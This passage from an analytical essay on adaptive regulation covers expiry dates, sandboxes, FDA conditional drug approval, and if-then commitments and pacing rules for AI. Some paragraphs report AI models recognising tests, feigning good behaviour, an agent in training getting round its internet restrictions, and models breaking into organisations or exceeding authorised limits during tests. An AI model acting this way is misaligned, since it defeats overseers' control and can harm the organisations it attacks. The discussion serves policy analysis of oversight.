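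The American record is mixed on whether governments can undo a bad rule. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the government had finished a related rule on reporting large models. The uptick rule on short selling, by contrast, lasted almost 70 years before the SEC tested and dropped it. A rule is likely to last longer if repealing it takes a new law, or if companies that have paid to comply want their competitors to pay too.

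The technology can also be hard to withdraw. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A legislature can repeal a needless reporting rule the following year, but a company can do very little about a dangerous open model it has already released. This is a reason to prefer early reporting rules to early bans, and to take extra care before an open release. It does not show that open releases should stop, since Lofgren was right that smaller companies depend on them.

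The sides also disagree about what tests can show. Lofgren's complaint in 2024 that nobody had reliable tests has held up well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They also report that models now recognise more often that they are being tested.

Lofgren saw the weak tests as a reason to postpone the bill, but they are just as much a problem for Casado's standard. If tests cannot show that a model is dangerous before its release, a government that waits to understand the marginal risk may learn about it only from the damage. Poor tests also make it less useful to require companies to publish their results. A regulator who doubts the tests can learn more from incident reports and records of how people use the models than from more test scores.

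## Can rules be written to change as evidence arrives?

Better evidence helps only if governments then change the rules, and they are often slow to do so, as the SEC was with its uptick rule. Lawmakers who expect to learn more can provide for changes when they write a rule. They can give the rule an expiry date, let companies try products under supervision, approve a product on condition that its maker proves its value later, or announce in advance how they will respond to a certain test result.

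### Expiry dates

An expiry date ends a rule on a set day unless the legislature renews it. Whoever wants to keep the rule then has to make the case for it, whether they support a restriction or hold a permission. Bayer would have had to do this to keep the permission for its GM maize after October 2006.

In 1998 the US Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the question. The commission split, and Congress repeatedly extended the ban before making it permanent in 2016. A 1994 ban on some semi-automatic rifles and large magazines, by contrast, lapsed after ten years. The law had exempted magazines that people already owned, so millions stayed in circulation. Christopher Koper, a criminologist who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department in 2004, wrote that it was too early for a firm judgement about its effect on gun crime.

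Both deadlines forced Congress to decide, but neither supplied the evidence for a decision. Lawmakers are more likely to have that evidence if they fund a study when they pass the rule and, as Campbell proposed, introduce the rule at different times in different places. The length of the term is harder to choose for AI. Ten years is far too long for a rule about models that developers replace every few months, but one year leaves little time for a study.

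### Sandboxes in practice

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the best-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. In the sandbox, a firm tests a new product on a limited number of real customers, with safeguards agreed with the FCA. The FCA may also relax some rules or grant a restricted licence. It accepted 50 of the first 146 applications, and 41 of those firms ran tests. In a 2017 review, the FCA reported that about 90 per cent of firms in the first group that finished testing went on towards a wider launch. The review had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have launched without the sandbox.

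Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, in research for the Bank for International Settlements, found that firms that entered the sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than firms that did not. The FCA might have picked better firms, so the researchers also compared early entrants with firms it accepted later, and the result held up. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms attract investors. It gives little evidence about whether customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules afterwards, which matter more if the purpose is to learn about harm.

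The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other countries. A company that follows the agreed sandbox plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act but still has to pay for any damage it causes. The deadline for setting up sandboxes was originally 2 August 2026, but the political agreement behind a later amendment to the Act moved it to 2 August 2027. The first main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. A country that waits until the deadline would therefore open its sandbox only four months before companies need the results.

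### Selling a drug first and proving it later

The United States has approved some drugs conditionally since 1992, when the FDA created its accelerated approval programme for serious diseases during the HIV crisis. A company can win this approval by showing that its drug affects a *surrogate endpoint*, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, instead of showing that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale, and the FDA can withdraw its approval if the trial fails.

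*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general, covers 278 applications that received accelerated approval up to the end of 2021. In May 2022, 104 still had unfinished trials, and 35 of those (34 per cent) had at least one trial past its original due date. Four were between five and nearly 12 years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

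A study in *JAMA Health Forum* found that more than half of confirmatory trials missed their deadlines. According to HCPLive, a medical news site, 93 per cent of trials for diseases other than cancer were late, against 46 per cent of cancer trials. These findings are consistent with the inspector general's, which covered only drugs whose trials were still unfinished.

Some delays have innocent causes, such as changes in the standard treatment or in who owns the drug (BioPharma Dive). But a company also has little reason to hurry when the drug is already on sale and a trial could end the sales. *When is a Confirmatory Trial “Underway” or Conducted with “Due Diligence” Enough* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025) explains that patients are less willing to join a trial that may give them a placebo once a doctor can prescribe the drug. Allowing the drug to be sold can therefore leave the trial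 without the comparison group it needs to show whether the drug works.

A delay in winning regular approval can be a warning that a drug offers less benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval, and found that the most beneficial uses tended to win it soonest.

Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for 12 years. The FDA approved it in February 2011, based on a small study that suggested it reduced early births. FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023) describes what followed. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, showed neither fewer early births nor healthier babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. Meanwhile,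 women were taking a drug that can cause blood clots and depression. The agency withdrew approval on 6 April 2023. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the FDA had formally forced a drug approved on preliminary evidence off the market. Earlier companies had given way once the agency made its intentions clear, but a company that resisted could gain years of sales.

Early access also extended many patients' lives. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated its effect on about 179,000 Medicare patients, mostly over 65, who received cancer drugs for 90 uses during the period of early access. Together they gained about 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost to Medicare of $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year gained. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. More than half of the patients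 took a drug for a use that had shown no survival benefit, and 17 per cent took one for a use that later lost its approval. A stricter programme could have kept most of the benefit at a much lower cost, but only if the FDA could have identified those three approvals in advance.

The final decision can also be lenient. Of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, the FDA moved 63 per cent to regular approval, but only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024).

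Congress tightened the accelerated approval programme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, set targets for recruiting patients, and use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. Companies must report progress every six months, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists. The change seems to have had some effect. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that ten of the 11 novel drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had a confirmatory study completed or under way. According to the FDA, the cancer drug Pepaxto was the first to go through the faster withdrawal procedure. It lost its approval in 2024, three years after receiving it.

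A trial can count as "under way" with very few patients, though. When the FDA approved the melanoma treatment Amtagvi in February 2024, its confirmatory trial had assigned five of a planned 670 patients. A month later, the agency turned down a lymphoma drug for two uses because its trials had not progressed far enough. Tobolowsky and colleagues report that draft guidance from January 2025 requires a trial to have started recruiting and to have a credible completion date. Under the guidance, the FDA may also require full recruitment before approval if patients would be hard to enrol afterwards. These requirements are sensible because they secure the comparison group before sales begin.

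A strict conditional route can also lead people to use an easier one. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study of 385 cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2025, which found that approvals based on trials without a control group were increasing. If a company can get regular approval with weak evidence, it avoids the duty to confirm that evidence.

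Conditional approval would be harder to use for AI than for drugs. A drug stays the same during its confirmatory trial, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. The FDA could still stop the sale of Makena 12 years after approving it, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded copies.

### If-then commitments

With an if-then commitment, a company or government decides on its response before it knows the result. In the basic form that Karnofsky (2024) describes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a developer whose AI model has a specified dangerous ability must delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree to this, because the safeguards are required as soon as a model has the ability, and if none ever does, developers lose little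 beyond the cost of testing.

Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, is married to Anthropic's president, disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and later joined Anthropic. But he is fairly frank in his article about the limits of voluntary promises.

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the *capability threshold* if it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggests that a substantial chance means more than 10 per cent. The *required safeguard* is that determined users reliably fail to get the advice and terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even store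 the model.

The difficult part is testing whether a model has crossed the threshold. Researchers can run an uplift trial, or give the model written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the threshold, but if it passes, the developer still doesn't know whether it has crossed. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with the safeguards due when tests suggest the threshold is near.

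Suppose a developer adopts the 10 per cent threshold, tests its model and gets the same result as the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 5.2 per cent of the people with AI completed the core tasks, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1 to 13 per cent. If the commitment applies only when a test shows a success rate above 10 per cent, the developer can release the model without further safeguards. If it applies unless a test rules out a rate above 10 per cent, the developer has to add them first. The same result can therefore lead to opposite actions, depending on how the threshold is worded. The developer also needs to compare the people with AI to those without it, because 6.6 per cent of those without it completed the tasks.

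If the developer has chosen the cautious wording, it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitors use and tightens security. It then hires people, called a *red team*, to try to get round the safeguards. If the red team fails, the developer releases the model. Otherwise, it holds the model back and tries again. Anthropic did something similar when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025.

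In the policies Karnofsky describes, the company chooses the tests, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and judges the safeguards, although some policies involve the board and promise outside audits. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing for large profits. He thought regulators might be able to turn proven practices into law in about two years. He also thought the method was unsuitable for harms that build up from many small incidents, which would include much of the harm from disinformation.

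People may also get used to a danger as it approaches. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a reasonable person in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or feign good behaviour. Models have since done this or come close, and nobody paused because of it. This is a good reason to write triggers down early, although the argument is somewhat unfair because anyone can choose a trigger in hindsight. The post also admits that nobody knows which safeguards are appropriate.

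### Triggers under pressure in 2026

When Karnofsky wrote, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with one that relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

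There is some case for the change, because the public may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one overtakes it. Karnofsky had recommended an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival was close to building a better model. But leading AI companies are usually close together, so Anthropic's condition may excuse it from pausing in most of the cases where a pause would matter. Anthropic also needed no one else's consent to make the change.

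OpenAI's triggers did lead to action. On 1 September 2026 it declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" for hacking, the highest level in its framework. It restricted Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days after the declaration, it began releasing a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Under the 2023 framework that Karnofsky describes, a model that was still at the critical level after safeguards could not be developed further. OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, and when Astra reached that level in 2026, the company restricted access instead of halting development.

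OpenAI did pause some of its work, but mainly in response to incidents. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. The *Wall Street Journal* then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

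These decisions were expensive, so they are evidence that companies will sometimes stop when a danger becomes concrete, but they are weaker evidence that if-then commitments work. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, which leaves the company to decide which safeguards are enough. A good commitment would have stated the conditions for restarting before the incident.

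Governments mostly responded with inquiries and voluntary agreements. A US senator opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a non-binding accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

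The new state laws are binding, but they don't link particular test results to particular restrictions. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework says that a certain test result will trigger a restriction, the company is legally bound by that trigger for as long as it stays in the framework. The company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also has a reason to write vague triggers, since precise ones are easier to break.

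### Pacing AI when nobody knows how well safety research works

A trigger can determine when a developer slows down, but the benefit depends on what researchers achieve with the extra time. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies rules for pacing AI when nobody knows how productive safety research is. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit instead deals with uncertainty about the danger itself.

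In Gan's model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Danger comes both from running the current model and from moving to a stronger one. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces both dangers for every later model:

danger per month = (danger from running + danger from advancing) × e^(−S).

A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of a catastrophe below a ceiling. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up.

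Gan takes his main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so S has to reach about 4.05, the natural logarithm of that ratio. A company that used all its computing power for safety research could add at most 0.236 a month. The time it needs is therefore at least

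4.05/(0.236 × a) months,

where a is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's central estimate. If a is 1, this is about 17 months, which fits into the 30 available (18 plus 12). If a is 0.5, it is about 34 months, which doesn't. Below 0.57, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan then looks for a rule that works at low productivity. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then develops new models at the original pace. Computing power quadruples during that year, so developing models at that pace takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This plan keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. At that productivity, it reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent but gives up 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The plan is harder than that figure suggests, because customers would get nothing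 for the first 30 months. If the regulator knew that a was at least 1, a plan with 7.5 months of initial safety research would give up only 4.1 per cent.

Other rules fix how the company uses its computing power and let the risk vary. Gan compares these rules with the ceiling in ten versions of the model with different assumptions about safety research.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
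|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | 15 to 71 points lower |
| A 12-month pause, with the freed computing power used for safety research | 21 to 68 points lower |
| Using only older models for AI research | From 12 points higher to 36 points lower |
| A ceiling on monthly danger | From 24 points higher to 74 points lower |

*Range over Gan's ten versions, compared with development at full speed.*

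The rules that move computing power into safety research early are the most reliable. But if that research achieved nothing, requiring minimum shares of computing power for it would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development leaves dangerous models running for longer. A ceiling could also delay development by up to 25 months if productivity were half the central estimate.

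The 75 per cent figure is much higher than most experts' estimates, but Gan shows that a lower one would not change the productivity needed, provided the ceiling fell in proportion. More depends on his other assumptions, that the company obeys the rule, that outsiders can measure the monthly danger, and that what researchers learn from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost, the 12-month plan would need productivity above the central estimate. The assumption that outsiders can measure the danger is the hardest to accept, because forecasters disagree by a factor of about eight over the chance of extinction by 2100. Regulators may have trouble telling safety research from other research, but they can observe computing power much more easily than danger. This is a practical reason to prefer minimum shares to a ceiling, even though a ceiling could achieve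 more.

### Can a company's own trigger bind it?

A company that sets its own trigger will usually set it too high, even if it is honest. Suppose a pause would cost the company 100 and prevent a catastrophe that would cost the public 10,000, of which the company would bear 1,000. By the C/H rule, the public would want a pause when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 per cent, but the company would want one only above 10 per cent. When the chance is between 1 and 10 per cent, the company has a reason to run another test or read an unclear result favourably.

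Outside evaluators could reduce this bias if they chose the tests and published the results, but they would need to know about a model well before its release. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that developers disclose which internal teams and outside bodies will test a model, what resources they have, and how many weeks or months they will get. This disclosure would show in advance if a company had allowed too little time for testing, such as three days for a test that needs three months.

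Verification could also make pausing less risky for Anthropic's competitive position. Its policy depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is, which it can only estimate from outside. If evaluators inside every leading company could confirm that all of them had paused, each company would have less reason to fear that a rival was catching up. A company outside the arrangement could still undermine it by not pausing.

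An evaluator can't stop a company from rewriting its policy. To prevent that, a regulator has to control the trigger, or a contract or law has to stop the company from weakening it on its own. Makena suggests that even this may not be enough, because the FDA had the legal power to withdraw it but took two and a half years to do so after proposing withdrawal.

Making permission lapse automatically would help. A regulator could allow a limited release for six months, for example, and let it continue only if outside testers confirmed by then that the safeguards worked. The company would then lose money from a late test rather than profit from it. The testers would also need a deadline, since a safe model could otherwise lose its permission just because they were slow.
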